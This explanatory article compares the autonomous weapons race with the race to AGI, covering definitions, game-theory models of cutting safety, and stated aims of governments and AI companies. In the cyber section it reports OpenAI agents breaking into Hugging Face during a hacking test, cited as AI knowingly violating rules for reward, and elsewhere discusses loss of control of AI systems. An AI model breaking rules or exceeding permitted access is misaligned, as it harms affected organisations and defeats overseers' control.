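# Narrow and broad AI races: autonomous weapons competition compared with the race to artificial general intelligence

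## What an AI race is, and what safety means in it

An AI race is a competition in which companies, states or both speed up their work on artificial intelligence because each fears that a rival will get ahead. Two such races are under way. States are competing to field autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Companies, some with government backing, are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. The first race is narrow because it is over systems for one application, and the second is broad because AGI would do nearly everything. In both, a competitor may gain time by cutting safety, which means skipping, shortening or weakening the testing, review and safeguards that slow it down. Whether competitors are more tempted to do this in one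 race than in the other is an open question.

### Races and arms races

A race in the ordinary sense has a finish line. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to put a person on the moon, and the United States won in 1969. An arms race is a reciprocal build-up of military power between states, and it usually has no finish line. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships until they went to war in 1914. No single ship could have won that contest for good, because the other side could always build another.

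The EA Forum's *AI race*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines an AI race as a competition between teams to be the first to develop advanced AI. The first team gets all or most of the benefits because feedback loops magnify an early lead. For instance, a company whose AI could do AI research might use it to develop a successor while rivals were still catching up. At the extreme, the winner would "perhaps" gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Whether AGI would confer such an advantage is uncertain, but a competitor who believes it would will treat second place as nearly worthless, whereas a state that falls behind in an arms race can usually still catch up.

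According to the same EA Forum entry, some writers use "AI race" only for the pursuit of military superiority through AI, which others call an AI arms race, so the phrase can mean the AGI contest in one text and the weapons contest in another. Defining the race by fear of a rival covers both, but it also means that a party can race against a rival who is not racing. Some researchers cited in the entry therefore regard public talk of a winner-take-all contest as a hazard in itself, because it makes cooperation harder whether or not the description is true.

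### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. Examples include a chess program and drone software that picks out tanks in a video feed. Either may beat any human at its task but be useless outside it. A general-purpose model is one that people can put to many uses without rebuilding it. The main examples are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and run today's chatbots. The same model can draft a contract, write computer code and summarise an intelligence report. The companies that train the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

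AGI lies further along the same line, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, lies further still. There is no agreed test for either. The phrase "most cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which tasks count or how skilled the humans in the comparison have to be. The broad race therefore has an endpoint in principle, but the competitors may disagree about where it is and whether anyone has reached it.

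### Autonomous weapons and the human role

A weapon is autonomous because of how it functions, whatever it looks like. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a human activates the system, which then attacks based on sensor data and target characteristics that people defined in advance. The person who activated it may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

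Analysts commonly sort weapons by what the human still does:

- **A human approves each attack** ("in the loop"). The American MQ-9 Reaper is a remotely piloted aircraft. Its crew sits in a ground station, chooses the target and releases the weapon.
- **A human can veto** ("on the loop"). Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on ships against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires by itself, and the crew can stop it. The missile may be seconds away, so the veto is a thin one.
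- **No human acts after launch** ("out of the loop"). The Israeli Harpy flies to an area, circles until its sensor picks up an enemy radar, and dives onto it.

Harpy homes in on radio emissions and needs nothing a computer scientist would now call AI. Autonomy and AI are separate properties, so the competition over autonomous weapons is an AI race only to the extent that states use AI to find and choose targets. Crews can also adjust the degree of human involvement in some weapons, for example by switching a Phalanx between modes, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which mode was in use. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya, but nobody has publicly established whether a human picked the targets.

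States have not agreed on a binding definition of an autonomous weapon, and their national definitions differ. The US Defense Department's definition, as quoted by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, covers any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if a human supervisor can override it. The Phalanx gun meets this definition. France has reserved the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which excludes a gun that follows a fixed programme. Some other definitions are broad enough to include naval mines.

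The distance has recently shrunk. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text in September 2026, through a Group of Governmental Experts that meets in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The experts chose to "characterize" lethal autonomous weapons, a more cautious verb than "define". Their text describes these as weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, without intervention by the human operating the system. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, had called the July draft of this description workable and urged states not to weaken it. The chair was still circulating new wording for it on 31 August, the first day of the final session, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament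 office. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) criticizes the experts' report as a whole as "significantly watered down".

How much the countries have really agreed on is debatable. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari compares the formula with earlier drafts, which referred to "functionally integrated" components. That wording excluded a weather station that sent data to a missile battery from the weapon system, because the battery could fire without it. The new wording covers components that merely operate together, which is a looser category. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another confirm it and a third machine strike it, with the roles changing from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which components make up the "weapon". The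 chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts it. The difference matters in practice because any component that belongs to the weapon may need a legal review before a state can use it.

In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference left open whether the instrument should be binding.

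### What safety consists of

A weapon is meant to do harm, so safety in a weapons programme means that the weapon hits what its commander intended and nothing else, and stops on command. For a frontier AI developer, safety means that a model does not help users do grave damage and does not itself act against the intentions of the people running it. Safety procedures are the steps towards those ends that slow a competitor down, cost it money or reduce its system's performance.

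| Autonomous weapons | General-purpose models on the way to AGI |
|---|---|
| **Test and evaluation:** formal trials of whether the weapon works and is safe before it goes into service | **Dangerous-capability tests:** trials of whether a model could, say, help someone to make a biological weapon |
| **Legal review:** a check on whether use of the weapon would break international law | **Alignment work:** research and training to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend |
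| **Limits on use:** where, for how long and against what the weapon may operate | **Containment during training:** barriers between an unfinished model and outside computers |
| **Operator training:** teaching crews what the weapon can and cannot do | **Staged release:** access for a few users first and for more users later |

The weapons column follows the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated December 2025 that the Geneva experts changed before adopting the September version. Under the draft, states should review a weapon's legality during its study, development and acquisition, and again whenever a modification significantly affects how it identifies, selects and engages targets. An army that sends new targeting software to its drones every few weeks could therefore have to carry out a review every few weeks. Commanders should restrict the types of target, the duration,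 the area and the number of attacks, and the weapon should not be able to change its own mission significantly, for example by learning in flight, without human intervention. These measures make a weapon more predictable but, in a narrow military sense, less useful, because a drone allowed to attack only inside a fixed area will pass over a target just outside it. Crews need training partly because of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement.

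Developers of general-purpose models discover much of what a model can do only after training it, so their testers have to look for abilities that nobody asked for. An army that orders a tank-recogniser, by contrast, knows what it is for and can test it on tanks. Alignment work is easy to cut without anyone noticing, because it has no settled method and no agreed point at which it is finished. Containment matters because a model in training may already be running code and using tools, and can do damage before it has any customers. Staged release is the simplest of these four practices to understand and perhaps the most commercially frustrating, since the developer withholds a finished product from most buyers.

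### Why competition can reward cutting safety

Suppose two equally skilled rivals, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10. Each decides whether to keep its safety procedures or cut them. If both make the same choice, they move at the same speed and each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average. If only one cuts them, it finishes first and takes all 10. A rival that cuts them also loses an average of 2 to accidents.

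| | B keeps safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safety** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A cuts safety** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B keeps safety, A gets 8 by cutting it and 5 by keeping it. If B cuts safety, A gets 3 by cutting and 0 by keeping. A does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut and get 3 each, when they would have got 5 each if both had kept safety. Neither gains a lead over the other, and they now have the accidents as well.

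Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. It can arise even when neither rival is reckless or stupid. A mutual promise helps little unless each side can check that the other is keeping it. The EA Forum entry applies the same logic to AI. A team can plausibly improve its chances by relaxing precautions, and the size of the prize gives it a motive to do so. Researchers have since built more complex formal models.

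The table is based on the assumptions that cutting safety increases speed and that the rivals play only once. The first need not be true, since a weapon that jams in the field, or a model that customers do not trust, may leave its maker further behind. If the rivals instead play repeatedly, and each maintains safety until the other cuts it and then cuts it in every later round, a party that cuts first gains 3 in that round (8 instead of 5) and loses 2 in each later one (3 instead of 5). With these numbers, maintaining safety is at least as good as cutting it if the chance of another round is always at least 60 per cent. Arms races tend to have further rounds. A race whose winner dominates everybody has none after the finish, though the successive models that developers release along the way may serve as rounds of a kind.

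Whether the parties cut safety also depends on who suffers from the accidents. The loss of 2 in the table is own risk, meaning harm to the party that cut safety. For example, an army that rushes a drone into service may find that the drone mistakes the army's own vehicles for the enemy's. Own risk discourages cutting safety. Before accidents are counted, cutting safety adds 5 to a party's prospects whatever its rival does, so if the loss from accidents to the party that cut safety is more than 5, both parties keep safety and the dilemma disappears.

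Shared risk is harm that falls on everyone. If a developer rushes out a powerful AI system without checking its goals, loses control of it, and the system spreads through the world's computers, the careful rival suffers too. In the example, suppose each party that cuts safety causes an average loss of 4 to both. A still does better by cutting safety, getting 6 rather than 5 if B keeps safety and −3 rather than −4 if B cuts it. Both therefore cut safety and end up at −3. If the same loss of 4 fell only on the party responsible, both would still cut safety, but each would end up at 1. A self-interested competitor counts the damage it does to itself but ignores the damage it does to its rival.

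Both races carry risks to everyone and risks to the competitor that causes them. An autonomous weapon that fired by mistake during a crisis between nuclear-armed states could endanger everyone, and a developer whose model leaks its customers' data will lose those customers. Other harm falls only on people who are not competitors. When an autonomous weapon kills civilians in another country, the army that used it takes their deaths into account only if a court, an ally or its own public penalizes the army.

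## How AI races have been sorted into narrow and broad

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy distinguished between narrow and broad AI races in *Beyond MAD?* (2018), an article in a journal of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. They wrote that an AI arms race could be over "narrow" systems or over AGI. A narrow race would consist mostly of rival military programmes to develop autonomous weapons and "intelligent controllers", such as software that flies drones in air combat. A broad race would consist of rival programmes to build the first AGI. They called both contests arms races, although only the race to build AGI has a defined end point.

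They inferred that states would want to build AGI before anyone else, and that this "quest for priority" could be disastrous because competitors would cut corners on safety. They expected the same of some companies, and compared them with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The comparison is odd because NASA was not racing anyone in 1986. It was trying to keep to a launch schedule, so the example suggests that an organisation can neglect safety even when there is no prize for coming first.

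Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy did not compare how strongly the two races encourage developers to cut safety. Their main comment on autonomous weapons was that safety experts and ethicists were right to fear their use in war. They did not argue that weapons programmes would be more careful than AGI developers, though a reader may infer that AGI developers have a stronger reason to cut safety, since one of them might win the whole prize permanently.

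The "MAD" of the title is mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy thought that MAD would not be enough to restrain states with AGI. Such a state might find a way to wreck a rival's economy, or spread code that disables its power grid, well before anyone fired a weapon.

Scholars of international relations have concentrated overwhelmingly on narrow AI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper instead compares the race to AGI with past arms races. In both, a rival may pull ahead, and the fear of this may start a war. The race to AGI adds the danger that people lose control of the AI, which would threaten the winner along with everyone else.

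### Race rhetoric and actual races

Sorting AI races into narrow and broad assumes that such races exist. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the narrative of a race from an actual race and assessed the risks of both, which include corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the narrative had some basis, since research groups in industry were competing for a limited pool of talented people and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. But talk of a race does not always match what companies and states do. A company can cite a foreign rival to fend off regulation even if that rival is not hurrying, and a state can speed up its AI development without announcing it.

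Rendall and colleagues think that talk of a race does not match reality, at least for the broad race. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they quote a later essay in which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American policy has not been consistent either. Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its highly capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions, whereas a government bent on winning would presumably have kept them at home. However, the story could still become true if China came to believe it.

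A similar worry applies to weapons. *Killer Apps* (2019), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the "AI arms race" narrative as a mistaken view of the risks that creates new risks. A government that believes its rivals are rushing may field an untested weapon even if those rivals are far from a breakthrough.

### Whether "arms race" is the right name

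In 2015 AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter about autonomous weapons that a global AI arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. By 2021 both critics and supporters of military AI were using "AI arms race" as a catchphrase, as Paul Scharre observed in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the phrase is wrong.

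Others had already questioned whether competition in AI is an arms race. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, did so in the title of *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019). The same year, Heather Roff wrote an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* titled "The frame problem: The AI 'arms race' isn't one". In *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, the introduction to that issue, Mecklin (2019) found the comparison with the nuclear arms race misleading because AI is many technologies, and most of their uses are probably not military.

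The usual alternative is to compare AI with electricity or the combustion engine, as CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) does. A country can use electricity better or worse than its neighbours, but it can't win a race for electricity itself. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) concludes that countries will develop algorithms for different purposes, so there will be many AI arms races rather than a single military one. That would mean many narrow races and no broad one.

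The same premise can support the opposite conclusion. *Are the United States and China locking themselves into an Artificial Intelligence 'arms race'?* (2018), a Cambridge University Press blog post, cites the long-term economic and security effects of general-purpose technologies as the reason to speak of an arms race rather than ordinary commercial competition. Defense One (2018) likewise described AI as strategic well beyond the military, and said its effects on employment might destabilise countries more than AI weapons would. A lead in a technology that improves everything else could be worth more than a lead in any weapon. The comparison with electricity is also weaker for AGI than for today's AI, because feedback loops might magnify an early lead.

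In an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that academics define an arms race as above-normal defence spending that results from competition between two countries. A couple of years earlier, Bloomberg had estimated from the Pentagon's budget that AI made up about 1 per cent of it. The Pentagon had no good figure of its own. In Scharre's view, 1 per cent is "not even a priority", let alone an arms race.

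That estimate was already old when he cited it, and AI is easy to undercount because much of it is software inside ships, aircraft and missiles that the budget lists under other names. Spending is also a poor measure of haste. In the same interview, Scharre described a possible "arms race in speed", in which each military hands more decisions to machines because the enemy's machines react faster, even if neither side is comfortable with it. An army could do that on a small budget by changing the rules for when a crew has to approve an attack.

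Scharre prefers to call the military contest an "adoption competition". He puts the gap between leading American and Chinese AI laboratories at perhaps six to twelve months, and thinks the US military is at least five years behind the frontier in using what they produce. A one-year lead in the laboratory therefore gives an army almost no advantage. The advantage goes to whoever works out how to use the technology, as with the tank and the aeroplane. If he is right, the pressure to hurry falls on the steps between acquiring a system and fielding it, which include test and evaluation and operator training. An adoption competition may therefore put no less pressure on safety procedures than an arms race, even though it sounds calmer.

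### Goals, competitors and capabilities

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define a race to AGI by motive. A party is racing if the aim of reaching AGI before others mainly drives its decisions about frontier AI development. Such a party avoids anything that would slow it down and tries to slow its rivals. In a footnote, they add that a race also needs a clearly defined goal state. For example, they say there is "no GDP race" because countries want to be richer but no level of income ends the competition. The only plausible goal state they find for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, and they doubt that the first AGI would confer one.

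The competition over autonomous weapons is not a race by this criterion, because no weapon ends it. But the criterion may be too strict. The moon race had a clear goal, and reaching it gave the United States considerable prestige but no power to dominate the Soviet Union. Being first to AGI could also be a finish line, even if rivals caught up a year later.

Competitors also have to be able to recognise the finish line. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, relays a report that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. OpenAI's accounts would show when it had met that definition, but the definition would be of little use to a government that feared domination by a foreign AGI.

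Aguirre, a physicist, prefers to describe AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is how independently a system acts, generality is the range of tasks it can take on, and intelligence is how well it does them. A self-driving car is highly autonomous but handles few kinds of task, while a chatbot that waits for instructions can take on many but has little autonomy. He defines AGI as a system that has all three properties at or above the level of top human experts, and he thinks the worst risks come from this combination. He would impose the strictest legal liability on developers of systems that score highly on all three, and a lighter form on developers whose systems lack one of them.

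Autonomous weapons belong next to the self-driving car on these axes. "Narrow" refers only to generality, so it leaves out autonomy, the property that makes these weapons controversial. Removing the human operator from a drone makes it more autonomous but no more general. A narrow system can also be a serious danger. Aguirre would put an AI with expert knowledge of viruses under stricter regulation even if it only answered questions.

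*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sorts races by competitor instead, into a military AI arms race and a corporate AI race. This is close to the division between autonomous weapons and AGI, but states may also want AGI, and companies build most weapons. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy also count "rogue actors" as possible AGI developers, meaning individuals or groups outside any government or company. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes are serious competitors today, because most could not afford to train a frontier model.

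### Six cases

These classifications rely on five features of a competition: its goal, whether it has a finish line, who competes, how large the prize is, and whom a failure harms. The table shows these features for six cases.

| Case | Goal | Finish line | Competitors | Prize | Whom a failure harms | Kind of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loitering munitions** (drones that circle until they find a target) | Destroy one type of target | None | States, arms makers | An edge until the enemy adapts | Own troops, civilians nearby | Narrow |
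| **Drone swarms** (many drones that coordinate with each other) | Attack faster than people can respond | None | States, arms makers | Perhaps a new way of fighting | Own troops, civilians; both sides if a crisis escalates | Narrow |
| **AI in nuclear command** (warning, advice or launch) | Detect and answer an attack in time | None | Nuclear-armed states | A secure ability to retaliate | Everyone | Narrow goal, shared risk |
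| **Targeting decision support** (software that proposes targets to people) | Find more targets sooner | None | States, software companies | More strikes, faster | Mainly civilians | Mixed |
| **Offensive cyber agents** (AI that breaks into computers) | Enter or disable a rival's systems | None | States, criminals, frontier developers | Anything from secrets to control of a power grid | The target and bystanders | Mixed |
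| **Frontier model training** | AI that does nearly everything | AGI, with no agreed test | A few companies, some with state backing | A share of the world's wages, perhaps dominance | From customers to everyone | Broad |

Loitering munitions are the easiest case to classify. Radar crews can defeat the Israeli Harpy by switching off their radars, and the manufacturer's later Harop also carries a camera, but neither the tactic nor the camera ended the contest.

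Frontier model training is nearly as easy to classify. The prize is large because a general system can be sold in every industry and an AGI could replace workers. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, and labour costs are a substantial part of that. Aguirre estimates that capturing even a fraction would bring in trillions of dollars a year. A failure may also harm people far beyond the party responsible. If it would harm everyone, the least careful competitor determines the level of risk for all the others. By contrast, an army that tests its drones properly has fewer accidents with them, whatever its enemy does.

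The race to build drone swarms is still over one application, but the winner may gain more than it would from other weapons. Scharre told Rodriguez that tens of thousands of drones were in use at the front in Ukraine, but that people steered most of them and the drones did not really cooperate. Drones in a swarm would share information and attack from several directions at once. Armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give direct orders to 10,000 people. Software might be able to coordinate 10,000 drones, though Scharre expects the change to take decades.

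### Cases that resist sorting

AI in nuclear command has one application, no finish line and at most nine competitors, which makes it narrow. But a failure could kill people all over the world, as people fear AGI might. The state responsible would probably be among the victims, since its enemy would retaliate, and this ought to make it careful. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might still appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Such a state may fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack more than it fears an error. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to AGI to encourage the automation of nuclear decisions, so the broad race could intensify this narrow one.

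A warning system is also hard to test because, as Scharre pointed out to Rodriguez, nobody knows what the data before a surprise nuclear attack would look like. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN, a system meant to predict an American attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks. KGB agents had an incentive to send in reports regardless of quality, and they filled the system with bogus data.

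Offensive cyber agents are difficult to classify as narrow or broad. They have one application, breaking into computers, but they rely heavily on programming skill, which frontier developers train into general-purpose models for their ordinary customers. A developer may therefore advance the competition in cyberweapons without intending to. In October 2025 Scharre thought that language models were not yet good enough at software engineering to act as self-adapting malware, but expected them to improve. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of this incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly violate rules in pursuit of reward.

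Cyberattacks also spread to unintended victims. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy give the example of WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017 so that its makers could demand payment. Unlike a misfiring drone, which can also do terrible harm, WannaCry copied itself. Its makers do not seem to have been well organised.

Targeting decision-support software is a borderline case in the competition over autonomous weapons. It is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each attack, but the approval may become a formality if the software proposes targets faster than anyone can check them. Some militaries also use frontier models for this kind of work, so the same model may belong to both the autonomous weapons race and the race to artificial general intelligence. Civilians bear most of the harm from a wrong target, so the risk to the army itself does little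 to restrain it.

### Two ends of a scale

Narrow and broad may be two ends of a scale. Aguirre describes his types of AI as points along continuous spectra. If they are, a narrow race would become a broad one gradually, and the temptation to cut safety should also change gradually. For example, a drone that recognises tanks could learn to recognise lorries, then to plan its own route, then to take spoken orders, and none of these steps would turn it into a different kind of machine.

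But incentives can change abruptly while the technology changes gradually. The two rivals A and B, for example, can sustain safety as long as they think the chance of another round is at least 60 per cent. If each small gain in generality makes them slightly more inclined to think that the next winner will end the contest, their estimate of that chance gradually falls. As it drops from 70 per cent to 61, each still does best by maintaining safety. At 59 per cent, the threat of future retaliation is too weak, and each does better by cutting safety.

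Fear of losing may have a similar effect. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who invoke the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in discussing an AI race. Officials who thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable might tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control of their own AI. An army would probably not accept such a risk for a better loitering munition, because it could expect to try again in a year or two.

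Another reason to think that the races differ in kind is that narrow systems can be tested more completely than general ones. Aguirre defines narrow AI as having a predictable scope and predictable behaviour, even if its individual results are surprising. A chess program may make a move that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. Testers of a narrow weapon can therefore draw up a reasonably complete list of things to check, and an inspector can see whether they skipped any. Nobody can write the full list for a general-purpose model, so a developer can stop early and still claim to have been thorough.

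The argument about incentives depends on how decisive the competitors believe winning would be, which need not depend on how broad the technology is. Some analysts worry that AI could locate a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence. Either system would be narrow, but it might allow its owner to threaten a nuclear power without fear of retaliation, which is close to a decisive strategic advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such systems, but a state that disagreed with him would have as much reason to hurry as any AGI developer. A developer that expected rivals to match its AGI within a year would be in much the same position as an arms maker that can compete again with its next drone.

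## What governments and companies say they are racing for

Competitors are more tempted to cut safety when the prize is larger, so it matters what they think they are competing for. American officials say openly that they are racing China, but they rarely say what winning would mean. Chinese official plans focus mostly on using AI in the economy and the armed forces. Companies, including some Chinese ones, say most plainly that they want AGI.

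### The United States

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the most explicit official call for a broad race. Its 2024 report recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to Rendall and colleagues. The programme would give multi-year government contracts to private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, but the commission has no power to start it.

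The Trump administration's policy plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), is vague about the goal. It declares that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, but it doesn't set a goal of building AGI. The administration expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. This race has no definite end, because a country can lose a market it has won. The administration is more specific about what it wants to remove. Rendall and colleagues quote its determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", which could include useful safety tests as well as pointless paperwork.

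In September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and everyone else. The slogan suggests he believes the contest is winner-take-all, though he didn't say what winning would mean. His vocabulary has since made his aims harder to interpret. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dislikes the word "AI", and his administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". He was presumably claiming a lead in AI, since nobody has announced a superintelligence. From now on, a search of American documents for "superintelligence" will return many that have nothing to do with the broad race.

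Democrats talk about racing too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples, including Joe Biden's farewell address. Biden said America, not China, must lead the development of AI, but he also called for safeguards. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". The paper argues that such talk has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. Biden's officials seem to have been blunter in private than he was. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes reporters who found that every background conversation with them came back to China.

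"Beating China" could mean reaching AGI first, selling more chips or having better drones. Few of these politicians said which they meant. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is about fielding military AI quickly, so it belongs more clearly to the narrow race.

### China

China's main civilian plan is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, published in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan calls for more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to adopt AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It also calls for an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. These targets are about using AI, and a country could meet all of them without building AGI. They resemble the competition to adopt AI that Scharre sees between armies,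 extended to a whole economy.

Chinese military writers describe warfare as passing from a mechanised stage to an "informatized" one, built on networks and precision weapons, and then to an "intelligentized" one, in which AI helps to find targets, control unmanned weapons and make decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Some of these writers foresee a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human commanders to follow. People in the AI field usually associate that word with superintelligence, but narrow systems could make combat that fast. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI in order to decide and act faster than its adversaries, a goal that belongs to the race over autonomous weapons and the software around them.

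On safety, Chinese leaders sound more cautious than Trump. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi Jinping, who urged safeguards at the White House in September, with Trump, who resisted them. When the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). However, such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leading country to slow down.

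### Companies

Developers have stated their aims in charters, essays and speeches.

| Company | Country | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | United States | AGI that benefits all of humanity (charter, 2018); later also superintelligence (Sam Altman, chief executive, 2025) |
| **Google DeepMind** | United States and Britain | AGI, the aim of DeepMind's founders since 2010 |
| **Anthropic** | United States | "Powerful AI", the term that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to AGI (2024) |
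| **Meta** | United States | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone (Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive, 2025) |
| **DeepSeek** | China | AGI (Liang Wenfeng, founder, 2024) |
| **Alibaba** | China | Superintelligence, with AGI as a step towards it (Eddie Wu, chief executive, 2025) |

These companies don't all have the same goal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while Meta's "personal superintelligence" is something like a very able assistant. Each could claim to have won by its own definition, and the others would probably carry on. They also have reasons to exaggerate, because promising AGI may attract investors and researchers more easily than promising a better chatbot. Their data centres don't show whether they are really pursuing AGI, since the machines used to train a would-be AGI also serve today's customers.

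In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international agency to regulate superintelligence. By May 2025, he was asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" at a Senate hearing, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. One can hold both views, but most safety procedures slow developers down at times.

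Meta's leaders have also both urged competition and warned about superintelligence. In an August 2026 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Three months later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". According to VOA, he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, and that researchers would have to leave the "default path". Wang uses the term in its strict sense, and Meta says it is building superintelligence.

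### The case that China's race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh claims in his essay *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing America to superintelligence comes almost entirely from US-linked actors. In that story, China is trying to get there first and turn superintelligence into lasting geopolitical dominance.

A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out similar reasoning. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. The strong version of the race story circulates almost exclusively in the West, and in important respects it does not match how China describes its own AI development. Many of its prominent promoters stand to gain from it through investment, looser rules or influence. On this view, the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

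Rendall and colleagues support Ó hÉigeartaigh by comparing AI with the nuclear arms race, which involved extreme secrecy and tight control of technology. They don't yet see that level of either in AI. They also think China doesn't obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying, they point out, comes from the technology industry. In past rivalries, groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats, and Rendall and colleagues think something similar may be happening now. They allow that some of the people making these claims believe them.

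People who profit from a claim may still be right, as when an arms maker warns of enemy missiles that do exist. The stronger part of the case is that China hasn't visibly behaved in ways that fit the story. For example, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A government that expected one decisive lead to settle everything would be unlikely to let its companies give their models away. But this is weaker evidence while China is behind, because a follower loses little by releasing its models and may take customers from the leader.

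Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is only about superintelligence, so he could be right even if the United States and China are competing hard over chips, exports and autonomous weapons. If he is right, the broad race takes place mostly inside the United States, and American law could hold most of the leading developers to the same safety procedures without a treaty with China.

### The evidence on the other side

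The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument comes from Chinese companies. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and Wu told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that Alibaba was aiming for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite in a footnote an October 2025 NBC News article headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". These statements are hard to attribute to American lobbyists, although Wu may have borrowed the idea from American rivals.

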